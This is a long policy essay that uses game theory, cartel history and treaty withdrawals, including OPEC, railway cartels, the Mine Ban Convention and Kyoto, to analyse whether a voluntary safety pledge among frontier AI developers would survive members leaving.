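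Australia led the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mined aluminium ore, and produced 30 per cent of the world's bauxite. It announced in 1991 that it would leave, and the association dissolved later in the decade. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) concludes that losing Australia's resources, market power and guidance weakened the association. Australia's exit was not the only cause, because other important members had also left and the association was short of money.

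Weights based on current capability can understate the effect of a small company's exit, because a lagging company that resumes training while the leaders wait may soon catch up. Companies may also care most about their closest competitor. If B and C sell the same coding tools to the same customers, C's departure could matter more to B than A's would.

If a pledge requires unanimity, these differences don't matter, because any exit releases everyone. F can end the agreement as easily as A can, and a buyer who wanted to end it could do so just by acquiring the cheapest signatory. On its stricter reading, Anthropic's June 2026 offer required unanimity. Drafters might still accept this requirement to attract a company that would not join otherwise.

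Unanimity affects when companies are allowed to leave, while staying thresholds describe when they want to. After F leaves a unanimous pledge, the other five are no longer bound, but they might all prefer to continue and could do so voluntarily. Conversely, if the pledge had a continuation floor of four members, B would still be bound after A's exit, even though it would rather leave.

### Leaving in anticipation

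People in Granovetter's model react to what others have already done, but companies also react to what they expect others to do. A developer that waits for proof that others have abandoned the pledge may start its next training run months behind a rival that acted on a guess.

In the pledge where C needs only three others, the exits should stop once A and B have gone. But if C wrongly believes that D is about to leave, it will expect to be left with only E and F, one company too few, and so it will leave first. D then has two others and needs three, so it leaves too, followed by E and F. C's belief was false when C acted on it, but the later exits would seem to confirm it.

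Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig described the same mechanism in their 1983 model of bank runs. A bank lends its depositors' money for long periods and gets less for the loans if it has to sell them in a hurry. Suppose 100 people each have $100 in a bank whose loans would raise only $8,000 today. If only a few people want their money, the bank can pay them and everyone else is safe. If all 100 ask at once, the first 80 in the queue are paid in full and the last 20 get nothing. Anyone who expects a run should therefore join it, even if every loan is sound. Calm and panic are both *equilibria*, meaning that no depositor can do better by acting differently while the others carry on as they are. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists bank runs among the applications Schelling suggested for his version of the threshold model, in which he also found that a group can have several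 equilibria.

Diamond and Dybvig showed that deposit insurance can prevent bank runs, because people who are certain to get their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it. AI developers have no equivalent protection, because nobody can insure them against losing their technical lead.

Their model does not settle whether calm or panic will occur. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin tackled that problem with *global games*, in which each player has slightly different information about the situation and is unsure what the others know. A simple version has two developers. Let g be what each gains from restraint if both stay in the pledge, and d the cost of being left behind:

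- a company that stays gets g if the other stays, and g − d if the other leaves;
- a company that leaves gets 0.

Both companies leave if g is below zero, and both stay if g is above d, since restraint is then worthwhile even alone. Between those values, both may stay or both may leave if they know g exactly. Suppose instead that each has a slightly inaccurate estimate of g and stays only if that estimate is above some cut-off. A company whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off cannot tell whether the other's is higher or lower, so it gives even odds that the other will stay. Its expected payoff from staying is therefore g − d/2. Because a company at the cut-off must be indifferent between staying and leaving, the cut-off is g = d/2.

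If d is 10, the cut-off is 5. If g is 4, both companies would be better off staying, but they leave because neither trusts the other enough. Reducing the loss from being left behind from 10 to 6 would lower the cut-off to 3 and preserve the pledge without making restraint more valuable. Earlier warning of a rival's exit is one way to reduce that loss.

Public news can do more damage than a private rumour with the same content. If B hears privately that A is for sale, B may worry. If the sale is widely reported, B also knows that C, D, E and F are worried, and that they know B is too. Executives could talk to reassure one another, as far as antitrust law allows, but a company planning to leave would give the same assurances.

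### Coalitions that stop shrinking

Economists who study cartels and environmental treaties have found, by contrast, that exits can stop before an agreement collapses. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry in which some firms form a cartel and restrict their output to raise the price. The outsiders sell as much as they like at that price, so they always earn more than the members. Even so, a member may do better by staying, because its exit would lower the price, and it may lose more from the lower price than it gains from selling freely.

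Let M(k) be a member's profit in a cartel of k firms, and O(k) an outsider's profit when the cartel has k members. The cartel is stable if it meets two conditions:

- *internal stability*, M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so that no member gains by leaving;
- *external stability*, O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining.

D'Aspremont and his co-authors proved that a stable cartel always exists among a finite number of firms with identical costs. They started with a cartel of one firm, which has no reason to leave. If an outsider would gain by joining, it joins, and would then lose by leaving. The cartel grows until no outsider would gain by joining or no outsiders are left. In their numerical example, the stable cartel has three members in any industry of four or more firms. The proof fails if the industry consists of infinitely many tiny firms, because one firm's exit then does not affect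 the price.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the same conditions to environmental treaties. A paper from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, sets out his model for ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is

wQ − cq²/2

where Q is the total reduction in pollution by all ten countries, q is the country's own reduction, w is 10 and c is 0.25. A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Members of a treaty take account of the benefit to one another, so with k members each cuts 40k.

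| Members | Net benefit of each member | Gain to a member from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 12,600 |
| 8 | 13,600 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 0 |

With these numbers, a country gains 200(k − 1)(k − 3) by leaving a treaty of k members. Every exit makes the remaining members worse off but also less tempted to follow, and at three members the temptation disappears. This happens because the members who stay respond to an exit by reducing their own efforts. When one of four members leaves, the other three cut their efforts from 160 units to 120. The departing country saves money but loses part of the cleaner environment that the others had been providing, and in a small treaty that loss is large compared with the saving.

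A treaty of three achieves little, raising the ten countries' combined net benefit from 38,000 with no treaty to 57,200, compared with 200,000 if all ten belong. Barrett (1994) concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. The size of the stable group also depends on the assumptions, ranging from no countries to all of them under other cost and benefit formulas that the FAO lists.

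The stability conditions assume that a member deciding whether to leave ignores any exits that might follow. If countries look further ahead, larger treaties can survive in the same example. A country that leaves a treaty of eight should expect others to follow until five remain. It would then get 11,800 as an outsider, less than the 13,600 it already gets as a member, so it stays. By the same reasoning, exits from the full group of ten would stop at eight instead of three. Expecting further exits deters a country from leaving here because it would still rely on the others' efforts, whereas in a bank run the same expectation leads people to withdraw their money.

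Carraro (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that payments between members can also bring more countries into a treaty, and possibly all of them, but only with some form of commitment. All these results concern membership, and McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, pointed out that most such models ignore whether members comply once they have joined. An AI pledge that satisfied both stability conditions could still fail because members cheated in secret.

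### Which model fits AI developers

In the threshold model, one exit increases the next company's gain from leaving, but in Barrett's example of the coalition model, it reduces that gain.

Competition between AI developers mostly favours the threshold model. When a country leaves Barrett's treaty, its extra pollution harms the other countries, and they cannot escape that harm by leaving too. A developer that resumes training can take customers, researchers and investors from developers that are still waiting, which may win some back by resuming as well. An earlier version of Carraro's paper, Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), found that large stable coalitions are possible when countries' environments depend little on one another, whereas frontier developers depend heavily on what their rivals do.

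The safety benefit of staying in the pledge could shrink as others leave or stay the same, depending on how the risk arises. If a single uncontrolled system would be enough for a catastrophe, restraint by four companies achieves much less when two others are racing, so each exit weakens the case for staying. If each racing company adds its own separate risk of a serious accident, a company that holds back still prevents its share after others leave, and its restraint keeps its value, as a country's pollution cuts do in Barrett's model.

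Two features of the industry favour the coalition model. First, there are few frontier developers, so each exit is large enough to change the others' behaviour, and a company thinking of leaving has to consider their response. Second, unless the pledge allows only full compliance or none, signatories could relax their limits after an exit instead of abandoning them, as the members of Barrett's treaty do.

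Whether one exit leads to others probably depends most on what the signatories promised. A cap on training puts a signatory at a disadvantage when rivals ignore it, so exits are likely to follow the pattern the threshold model predicts. A promise to report accidents or share safety research is little harder to keep after a rival leaves, and a smaller group could reasonably keep it. So far these are only inferences from the models.

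### Contagion or a common cause

Companies can leave a pledge one after another without any of them causing the others to go. A new law or a breakthrough by a developer outside the pledge might drive them all out. Anyone trying to save the pledge needs to know whether one exit is causing the next or all of them share a cause. If B is leaving because A left, a concession to B may be enough to stop the exits. If both are leaving because an outsider has overtaken them, C will soon face the same pressure whatever B decides. The same question applies to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate pledge whose members left in quick succession before it dissolved in 2025.

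Withdrawals from the Mine Ban Convention, the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, show how hard the two are to separate. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland announced its own plan on 1 April. All five countries had given formal notice by the end of August, and the dates alone make this look like a cascade.

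But all five countries border Russia, which never joined the convention and had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since invading it in 2022. The governments cited the Russian threat as their reason for leaving. Four of them recommended leaving on the same day, so none of the four was reacting to another's completed exit. Lithuania had also just left a separate treaty on cluster munitions, which suggests its view of the threat had changed before its neighbours acted.

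Hardly any of the more than 150 other members followed the five. Ukraine, which was already at war with Russia, tried to suspend its obligations that July. The exits therefore spread little through the wider membership. Norway also borders Russia and stayed, so the common threat was not enough by itself to make a country leave. Nor does the threat explain the timing, since the war was already three years old. Most likely the four governments shared a reason to leave and found it easier to act together, because each then faced only part of the criticism. That would be a threshold effect, confined to a few neighbours in the same danger. Unlike a reciprocal pledge, the convention does not release the other parties when one withdraws.

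Larger samples show a similar pattern. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They concluded that contagion across countries is not the norm. Withdrawals tend to cluster during geopolitical turmoil, or when a change at home leads one country to leave several organisations. In earlier statistical work, they had found that contagion was among the main factors linked to withdrawal. The findings are compatible, because one exit can raise the chance of another and still leave it low. They also found that about half the countries later returned. A developer could rejoin a pledge too, but it would keep any models it had trained in the meantime.

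In a 2024 study, they tested whether withdrawals shorten an organisation's life, using data on 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They found no statistically clear effect from withdrawals in general, or from the number or share of members leaving. The exception was the exit of a founding member, and every original signatory of an AI pledge would be one. Their estimate implies that an organisation was about five times as likely to die in the year after a founder left, other things being equal.

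A founder's exit may be a symptom of decline as well as a cause. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, lost several founders between 1965 and 1974 and dissolved in 1985. Disagreement over relations with France seems to have caused both the exits and the collapse.

Surprisingly, the study linked the exit of economically powerful members to longer survival, in some cases because the organisation reformed or the powerful state came back. The estimate is too extreme to take literally, since a figure like that usually means that no organisation in the sample died in the year after such an exit. It can't show how much the exit improved an organisation's chances of survival. The study also measured the death of organisations, not whether other members followed the first one out. Many of these organisations have staff, budgets and services that keep them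 going, whereas a reciprocal pledge may consist of little more than promises.

An exit can even strengthen the resolve of those who stay. Support for European integration rose in other member states after Britain voted to leave the European Union and the negotiations dragged on. Stefanie Walter noted in *Brexit Domino?* (2021) that America's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement had not produced strong popular pressure in other countries to leave, but that a successful challenge to an institution can encourage imitators. What happened to the first company to leave an AI pledge would matter in the same way. If A lost researchers and customers after leaving, B might be willing to stay with fewer partners than it had thought it needed.

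The companies' own explanations for leaving would be unreliable evidence that one exit caused another. A reciprocal pledge allows a company to leave once a rival has left, so company B would have reason to blame company A's exit even if B had already decided to leave. Dated records are harder to dispute. If A left in March but B had reserved chips in January for a training run the pledge prohibited, A's exit probably didn't cause B's.

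## Threatened release as a deterrent, and how cartels broke down

A company that knows its exit will free its rivals from the pledge may stay, like the members of the eight-country treaty in Barrett's example. Game theorists have worked out when such a threat is strong enough to hold an agreement together. Cartels provide more than a century of evidence on what happens in practice.

### The arithmetic of retaliation

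The prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race if two developers face it repeatedly, because a company that breaks the pledge must then deal with its rival's response. Under a *trigger strategy*, a company cooperates until another defects, then retaliates. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes the harshest version, the grim strategy, in which a company cooperates at first but never again after any defection.

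Suppose that in each round a developer values the possible outcomes, counting both profit and safety, as follows:

- T = 5 if it races while the other holds back;
- R = 3 if both hold back;
- P = 1 if both race.

The *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1. If both companies use the grim strategy, a company that keeps the pledge gets R in every round, and a company that breaks it gets T once and P from then on:

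keeping the pledge = R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

breaking the pledge = T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Keeping the pledge is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the threat works only if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If δ is 0.6, keeping the pledge is worth 7.5 and breaking it 6.5. If δ is 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7, so the threat fails.

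Automatic release makes the threat easier to believe, because a company considering leaving can read in the pledge that its rivals will be free as soon as it goes. Under elective release, it might hope that they would hesitate. But release only permits retaliation, so a company is deterred only by rivals that would actually resume training. A signatory with a staying threshold of zero would never do so.

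### When the contest may end soon

The discount factor combines two things:

δ = patience × probability that the contest continues

A company that values next year's payoff at 90 per cent of this year's is fairly patient. But if it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the contest will last another year, its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is too low to sustain restraint in the example. The contest could end because a government takes control of development, because the company runs out of money, or because one developer gains a lead that nobody can close.

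The possibility of a decisive lead weakens the threat further, since defecting may be how a company gets the lead. Let q be the probability that one round of racing alone puts the defector permanently ahead, so that it keeps getting 5 whatever its rivals do. Otherwise they catch up and everyone gets 1. The defector's expected payoff in each later round rises from 1 to 1 + 4q, and the condition for restraint becomes

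δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q)

The discount factor must be at least 0.625 if q is 0.2 and would have to be 1 if q is 0.5, so in the second case no company that discounts the future at all will hold back. Systems that design and train their own successors, the subject of Anthropic's June essay, are the most obvious way for a company to gain such a lead. A developer that expects to build one within a year or two may not care what its rivals do afterwards, and the threat of release would then fail when the pledge was most needed.

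Deterrence also weakens if the rivals are slow to respond, because the defector then collects the higher payoff for longer.

### Would the others carry out the threat?

Suppose company A breaks the pledge and company B retaliates. Both now get 1 in each round. Neither would want to stop retaliating alone, since it would then hold back while the other raced, but both would get 3 in each round if they went back to the pledge together. If A proposes this, B gains by agreeing. But if A can count on B's agreement, it gets 5 for one round by breaking the pledge and 3 in every round afterwards, which is always better than keeping it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, raised this objection to threats of permanent retaliation.

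The objection is especially strong for a safety pledge. B presumably signed because it thought unrestrained training was dangerous, and retaliating would add to that danger.

Farrell and Maskin themselves responded by looking for punishments that hurt the offender but not the victim. In the prisoner's dilemma, the offender can hold back alone for a while as a penance. Suppose a developer gets 0 when it holds back while the other races. If A defects, it must hold back for one round while B races, and then both return to the pledge. Over the two rounds A gets 5 + 0 by defecting, compared with 3 + 3δ by keeping the pledge, so the penance deters A if δ is at least two-thirds. B gets 5 during the penance, so it has no reason to cut it short. A accepts the penance because refusing would gain it 1 now but delay its return to 3.

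A longer penance can deter less patient companies. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that with suitable penances, cooperation in this game survives at the same discount factors as under the grim strategy, even when players can renegotiate.

The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually favourable case, though. Farrell and Maskin applied their test to two firms that compete on price and found that an agreement to share the full monopoly profit survives only if each firm gets at least about 32 per cent. If the firms choose quantities instead, each needs more than one-ninth. Lopsided agreements are therefore harder to protect against renegotiation. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a faulty step in the general proof behind such results, under slightly more demanding conditions.

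Farrell and Maskin also doubted that their definitions were right for more than two players, because some players could make a deal without the others. In a pledge with six signatories, B and C might privately forgive A while D, E and F were still preparing to retaliate. Economists have not agreed on a single answer, and *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls the problem "a longstanding challenge".

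Another reply relies on the rules for changing the agreement. In a model by Peter DeMarzo that Farrell and Maskin describe, any player can insist at any time on returning to the original plan, including its punishments. Similarly, a pledge could let a company rejoin only if every remaining signatory consents, so that A could not count on being forgiven. Delay would also make the threat more credible, because once B has hired staff, reserved chips and started a training run, returning to the pledge costs it more than it did on the day A left.

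Penance is harder to arrange for a safety pledge than for two firms selling the same product. Letting B exceed the limit while A waits would compensate B, but it would also add another unrestrained training run. It would be safer to make A stop training altogether while the others continue within the limit. The others would gain less from this than from racing, but they could enforce it without adding to the risk.

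### Price wars after false alarms

So far we have assumed that each company knows for certain what the other did. In Green and Porter (1984), *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, firms cannot see one another's output, only the market price, which falls both when a member secretly sells more than agreed and when customers buy less. If the price drops below an agreed trigger price, all the firms compete freely for a fixed time, then return to restraint.

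In this model nobody cheats, because the prospect of a price war makes cheating unprofitable. But demand sometimes falls far enough to start a price war anyway. The members can work out that weak demand caused the low price, but they still have to fight. If they ignored a low price whenever they believed nobody had cheated, each could cheat and claim that demand had been weak.

Suppose, with the earlier payoffs, that the price falls below the trigger in 5 per cent of rounds when everyone is honest and in 45 per cent when one member cheats. A cheater gains an extra 2 immediately but makes a war 40 percentage points more likely, and each round of war costs a member nearly 2. Two rounds of war are too few to deter cheating, but three are just enough if the members are very patient. With three-round wars, the group would spend an average of 3 rounds in every 23 at war even if nobody cheated.

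When evidence of cheating is uncertain, brief retaliation works better than permanent retaliation (the grim strategy). If one round in 20 produced a false alarm, permanent retaliation would almost certainly destroy the agreement eventually, even if every member were honest.

### The Joint Executive Committee

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried freight, mostly grain, from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The railways formed it in 1879, before the United States had a general law against cartels, so they could operate in the open. But like companies with a voluntary safety pledge, they had an agreement that no court would enforce. The committee gave each railway a share of the traffic and circulated weekly figures on what each had carried. A railway could still offer a shipper a secret discount, and its rivals could not be sure whether a fall in their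 own traffic was due to cheating or something else.

Robert Porter, who co-wrote the 1984 theory, tested it in 1983 on 328 weeks of data from 1880 to 1886. The data covered the price of shipping grain, the tonnage carried, the entry of new railways and whether the Great Lakes were free of ice, since ships took much of the grain when the lakes were open. He checked whether one pricing pattern could explain all the weeks or whether the railways had switched between two, and he rejected the single pattern. In cooperative periods the price was about two-thirds higher than in price wars under the same conditions, and the railways carried about a third less.

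These results show that the cartel fell apart and recovered several times, but not why the price wars began, because real cheating followed by forgiveness could produce the same prices. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) went back to the data to compare Green and Porter's explanation with one by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner. Their theory holds that cheating is most tempting in booms, when there is the most business to steal and later retaliation costs little by comparison. Ellison also looked for signs of secret price cuts. His estimates gave only "some support" to Green and Porter.

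The lakes may also have mattered because everyone knew they would thaw. Lobato and Walsh's *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* presents a model in which a cartel that foresees a large and lasting fall in demand cannot keep charging the most profitable price, even before demand falls, because future cooperation will be worth less and the threat of losing it deters less. Signatories to an AI pledge might likewise stop observing it early if they expected it to become worthless on a known date, such as when a new law took effect.

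Debt may also cause cartels to break down, because a firm with interest to pay may be unable to wait for the long-run benefit of cooperating. *The JEC Revisited* compares the indebted railways with the express companies of the same period, which were all creditors and whose cartel had no breakdowns. The two cartels differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that debt was the cause, but there is similar evidence from a much larger sample.

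### What ended 81 international cartels

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Earlier studies, each covering between 51 and several hundred cartels, found averages of 5 to 9 years. Cartels therefore don't necessarily collapse quickly, but they aren't especially durable either.

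| Immediate cause of the break-up | Cartels | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, without a member's application for amnesty | 49 | 7.8 |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growth of producers outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Cheating was the main cause of only six break-ups, although many of the other cartels put up with some cheating for years. In their 2006 survey of earlier research, Levenstein and Suslow had also concluded that cheating sometimes ended cartels, but that new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems. For example, Chinese producers outside the vitamin B6 cartel increased their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel gave up.

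The categories overlap, because a member that applies for amnesty has decided to leave and reports the others as it leaves, usually because the cartel is no longer profitable. The French company Rhône-Poulenc reported a cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive, when the cartel no longer had much effect on prices, but kept quiet about a more profitable cartel in another chemical.

Levenstein and Suslow then estimated how various features affected a cartel's chance of ending in any given year for reasons other than an outside investigation. They counted amnesty applications among these endings. Other things being equal:

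- cartels that had retaliated against a member were about four times as likely to end;
- cartels with an agreed way to compensate members who sold less than their share were about one-seventh as likely;
- cartels with a member whose income did not cover its interest payments were more than three times as likely.

The threat of retaliation was almost universal, but only 19 per cent of the cartels carried it out. That fits the theory, in which an effective threat rarely needs to be used. The high failure rate among cartels that did retaliate is harder to reconcile with Green and Porter's model, in which price wars keep an agreement alive. But retaliation may not have caused the failures. Levenstein and Suslow thought cartels that punished their members often had deeper disagreements about prices or market shares. The estimated link between retaliation and failure was also smaller, and no longer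 statistically clear, among the 57 cartels with figures on market concentration.

Some cartels survived conflict between their members. When the Danish firm Løgstør refused terms proposed by ABB, the largest producer of insulated pipes for district heating, prices in major markets fell by 20 per cent. The producers kept meeting, for a while in groups of two or three, and the cartel continued. Members of the organic peroxides cartel later disagreed about whether theirs had ended during the tensions of about 1992. Two remembered one cartel ending and another starting, while a third remembered a difficult period for the same cartel.

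Compensation worked by correcting small imbalances before they became grievances. In the vitamin A cartel, a company well over its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from companies that were under theirs. Members of cartels that could agree on such a system may have trusted each other more from the start, so compensation may explain only part of these cartels' success.

The result for companies in financial trouble supports the idea that patience matters. A firm close to bankruptcy needs money now and may not be around for its rivals to punish. General interest rates ought to affect patience too, but the evidence is mixed. Rates made no clear difference to the 81 international cartels. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, however, Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that the cartels broke up more often when real interest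 rates were high.

Theory also predicts that larger cartels are more fragile. If n firms share a monopoly profit equally, and one firm can take all of it for a single round before profits fall to zero, the discount factor must be at least (n − 1)/n for the cartel to hold. That is 0.5 for two firms and 0.83 for six. Yet the number of members made no clear difference among the 81 cartels, perhaps because the larger ones often had a trade association managing them.

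All these figures describe cartels that were caught. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates suggest that authorities discover 10 to 33 per cent of cartels. Cartels that collapse within months are especially likely to escape notice, so the true average life may be shorter than these figures indicate.

### Uralkali's exit in 2013

Potash is a fertiliser ingredient that few companies mine. Until 2013 the Russian producer Uralkali and Belarus's state-owned Belaruskali exported theirs through a joint sales company, the Belarusian Potash Company, which handled about two-fifths of world exports. Selling together let them cut output instead of prices when demand was weak.

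On 30 July 2013 Uralkali announced that it was leaving the joint company and would sell through its own trading arm. It blamed Belarus, whose president had ended the company's exclusive right to export Belarusian potash the previous December, and said Belaruskali had since been selling on its own. Uralkali also said it would put volume ahead of price, and its chief executive predicted that potash would fall from about $400 a tonne to below $300. Shares in potash producers around the world dropped sharply that day. In January 2014 Uralkali agreed to supply Chinese buyers at $305 a tonne, 24 per cent less than the $400 they had paid in the first half of 2013.

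The split did not cause all of that fall. The Chinese contract price had already come down from $470 in 2012, and buyers who heard a producer forecast lower prices had good reason to delay purchases. But the speed of the change shows how much of the price had depended on two companies' restraint.

Uralkali left even though it knew that the price would fall. It had some of the lowest costs in the industry, so it could expect to do better in a price war than most of its rivals. It also believed, or at least claimed, that its partner had already stopped cooperating. If so, staying would no longer have brought Uralkali the benefits of joint restraint, and it had less to lose by leaving. Canpotex, the North American joint sales company, stayed together, so the break did not spread to every agreement in the industry.

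### OPEC's price wars and departures

The members of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, are governments that set quotas for their oil production. Levenstein and Suslow excluded such state-run cartels from their sample because governments also pursue political aims. OPEC is still useful here because its members act in public and can withdraw.

OPEC's largest producer, Saudi Arabia, has retaliated more than once. In the early 1980s it cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 2.5 million to support the price, while other members exceeded their quotas. In the second half of 1985 it stopped supporting the price and raised production. The price of oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel to around $10 by the middle of 1986, and that December the members agreed on new quotas.

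The next example was much shorter. OPEC had been coordinating its output with Russia and other producers in a wider group, OPEC+. On 6 March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, Russia refused to make deeper cuts. Saudi Arabia responded by offering discounts and producing more, and on 9 March the price of Brent crude, an international benchmark, fell by about a quarter. By 12 April the two countries had agreed with the rest of the group to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day. The collapse in demand had made the price war unbearable for both, so the case is not evidence of how long they would have fought in normal times. Still, as Farrell and Maskin would predict, Saudi Arabia stopped retaliating once both sides could gain from a deal.

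Members have also left OPEC altogether. The dates and reasons below come mainly from Banker's *Пет държави са напуснали ОПЕК през годините* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of past departures that omits Ecuador's second exit.

| Country | Left | Returned | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 1992 | 2007 | Membership fee of $2 million a year and dispute over quotas |
| Gabon | 1995 | 2016 | Membership fee |
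| Indonesia | 2009 | January 2016 | Falling production had ended its crude exports |
| Indonesia | November 2016 | – | Refused to join a production cut |
| Qatar | January 2019 | – | Wanted to concentrate on natural gas |
| Ecuador | January 2020 | – | Public finances |
| Angola | January 2024 | – | Wanted a quota of 1.18 million barrels a day and got 1.11 million |
| United Arab Emirates | May 2026 | – | Wanted to produce more than its quota allowed |

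None of these exits released the other members from their quotas or led to a general collapse, and no member left in 2025. Most of the countries that left before 2026 were small producers, so their extra oil hardly affected the rest.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), by contrast, was OPEC's third-largest producer. It had about 14 per cent of the group's capacity, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, quoted in Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* (2026). On 5 April 2026 it agreed on production levels for May with seven other countries, according to The Whistler's *UAE Announces Withdrawal From OPEC, OPEC+* (2026). On 28 April it announced that it would leave both OPEC and OPEC+ three days later. The UAE had pumped 3.4 million barrels a day before the war with Iran and was investing heavily to reach a capacity of five million by 2027. It had complained for years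 that its quota did not reflect this expansion.

The threat of a price war was probably weak when the UAE left OPEC. Iranian attacks and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had cut OPEC's output by 27 per cent in March, so Saudi Arabia and its neighbours could not have flooded the market. NewsGhana's *UAE Quits OPEC After Nearly Six Decades in Historic Energy Shift* (2026) reported that oil stayed above $110 a barrel and barely moved on the news. The UAE can also balance its budget at a much lower oil price than its neighbours can, and Wood Mackenzie thought it better able to endure low prices. Wood Mackenzie also warned that competition for market share could push prices sharply lower in later years. The UAE's ministers denied that the decision was aimed at any other member and did not mention retaliation, so any influence the threat of retaliation had on their timing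 is only an inference.

In August, Oil & Gas 360's *Venezuela weighs OPEC exit as producer group faces growing fragmentation* (2026) reported that Venezuela, a founding member, was also considering leaving. If it leaves, that alone would not show that the UAE's departure was the cause, since Venezuela has its own reasons to want more production.

### How far the comparison holds

Like the members of a cartel, frontier developers are few, face a prisoner's dilemma and cannot rely on a court to enforce their agreement. Both groups need to check on rivals without giving them commercial secrets, and cartels found practical ways to do it. About 80 per cent of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample exchanged information on sales, output or prices. The pipe producers had their auditors certify each company's total sales, and the makers of cartonboard sent their figures to a firm in Zurich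 that was supposed to return only anonymous totals. An outside evaluator could report on each developer's use of computing power in much the same way.

Each member of a cartel can see the profit it earns by withholding output, but the main benefit of a safety pledge is a lower chance of disaster, which a company may not believe in and would share even if it left the pledge. Suppose a sceptical developer values joint restraint at 1.5 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. It would keep the pledge only if its discount factor were at least (5 − 1.5)/(5 − 1), or about 0.88. Threatening to race does little to deter a company that sees nothing wrong with a race. The other signatories would have to threaten something it values, such as its customers or its access to shared research.

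Cartels are also usually illegal, and roughly four-fifths of the sample ended with an investigation or a confession to the authorities. Amnesty rewards the first member to leave and can expose the rest to fines or prison. If developers first made sure that antitrust law allowed their safety pledge, they would face neither danger and could publish the terms and hire auditors openly. The average cartel life of eight years therefore does not predict how long such a pledge would last.

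Cheating on a cartel eventually shows up in prices or market shares, because the cheat has to sell something. A developer, however, can train a model in secret and use it internally for months. When a rival releases a surprisingly capable model, the rival may have broken the limit or found a better method. Like Green and Porter's firms, the other signatories would have an ambiguous signal, but they would get it later and less often than a weekly railway report.

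Releasing companies from a pledge by mistake would also do more harm than starting a price war by mistake. The railways could raise their rates again after a price war, and shippers enjoyed cheap transport in the meantime. A model that a company trains in retaliation still exists once the dispute is over, and the public bears much of the risk. A pledge that released its members whenever a rival's model looked suspiciously good would be a strong deterrent, but it would eventually release them by mistake. That is another reason to wait for an auditor's findings before releasing members, even though the delay gives a real cheat more time.

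## Withdrawals from the Kyoto Protocol and from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Kyoto Protocol and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance were open agreements, unlike most cartels, which work in secret, so that their members rarely explain in public why they left. Members of both agreements accepted costs for a benefit that outsiders would share, as the signatories of a safety pledge would. Kyoto, a 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, has had one formal withdrawal and still has 192 parties. The alliance, a voluntary association of banks that promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, closed ten months after its first big American member left.

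Neither agreement released the remaining members when one left, so both cases concern only the pressure that exits themselves create. A reciprocal pledge would also legally release the remaining signatories.

### The American refusal of 2001

The Kyoto Protocol limited each industrialised country's emissions for 2008–2012 to a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The limit was 92 per cent for the European Union, 93 for the United States, 94 for Canada and Japan, and 100 for Russia and New Zealand. China and other developing countries had no limits.

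The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it. In March 2001 President George W. Bush said that he opposed it because it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy. The United States was not a party and so could not withdraw, but its refusal to ratify nearly stopped the treaty from taking effect. The treaty needed at least 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (United Nations, 1997). The American share was 36.1 per cent, which left 63.9 per cent among the other industrialised countries.

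Russia, with 17.4 per cent, could now block the treaty by itself. Japan, with 8.5 per cent, could block it if Australia, with 2.1 per cent, also stayed out. At talks in Bonn and Marrakesh later in 2001, Japan, Canada and Russia won generous credits for the carbon that their forests absorb. When Russia eventually ratified, it pointed out in a statement reproduced in the United Nations treaty register that Kyoto could take effect only with Russian ratification.

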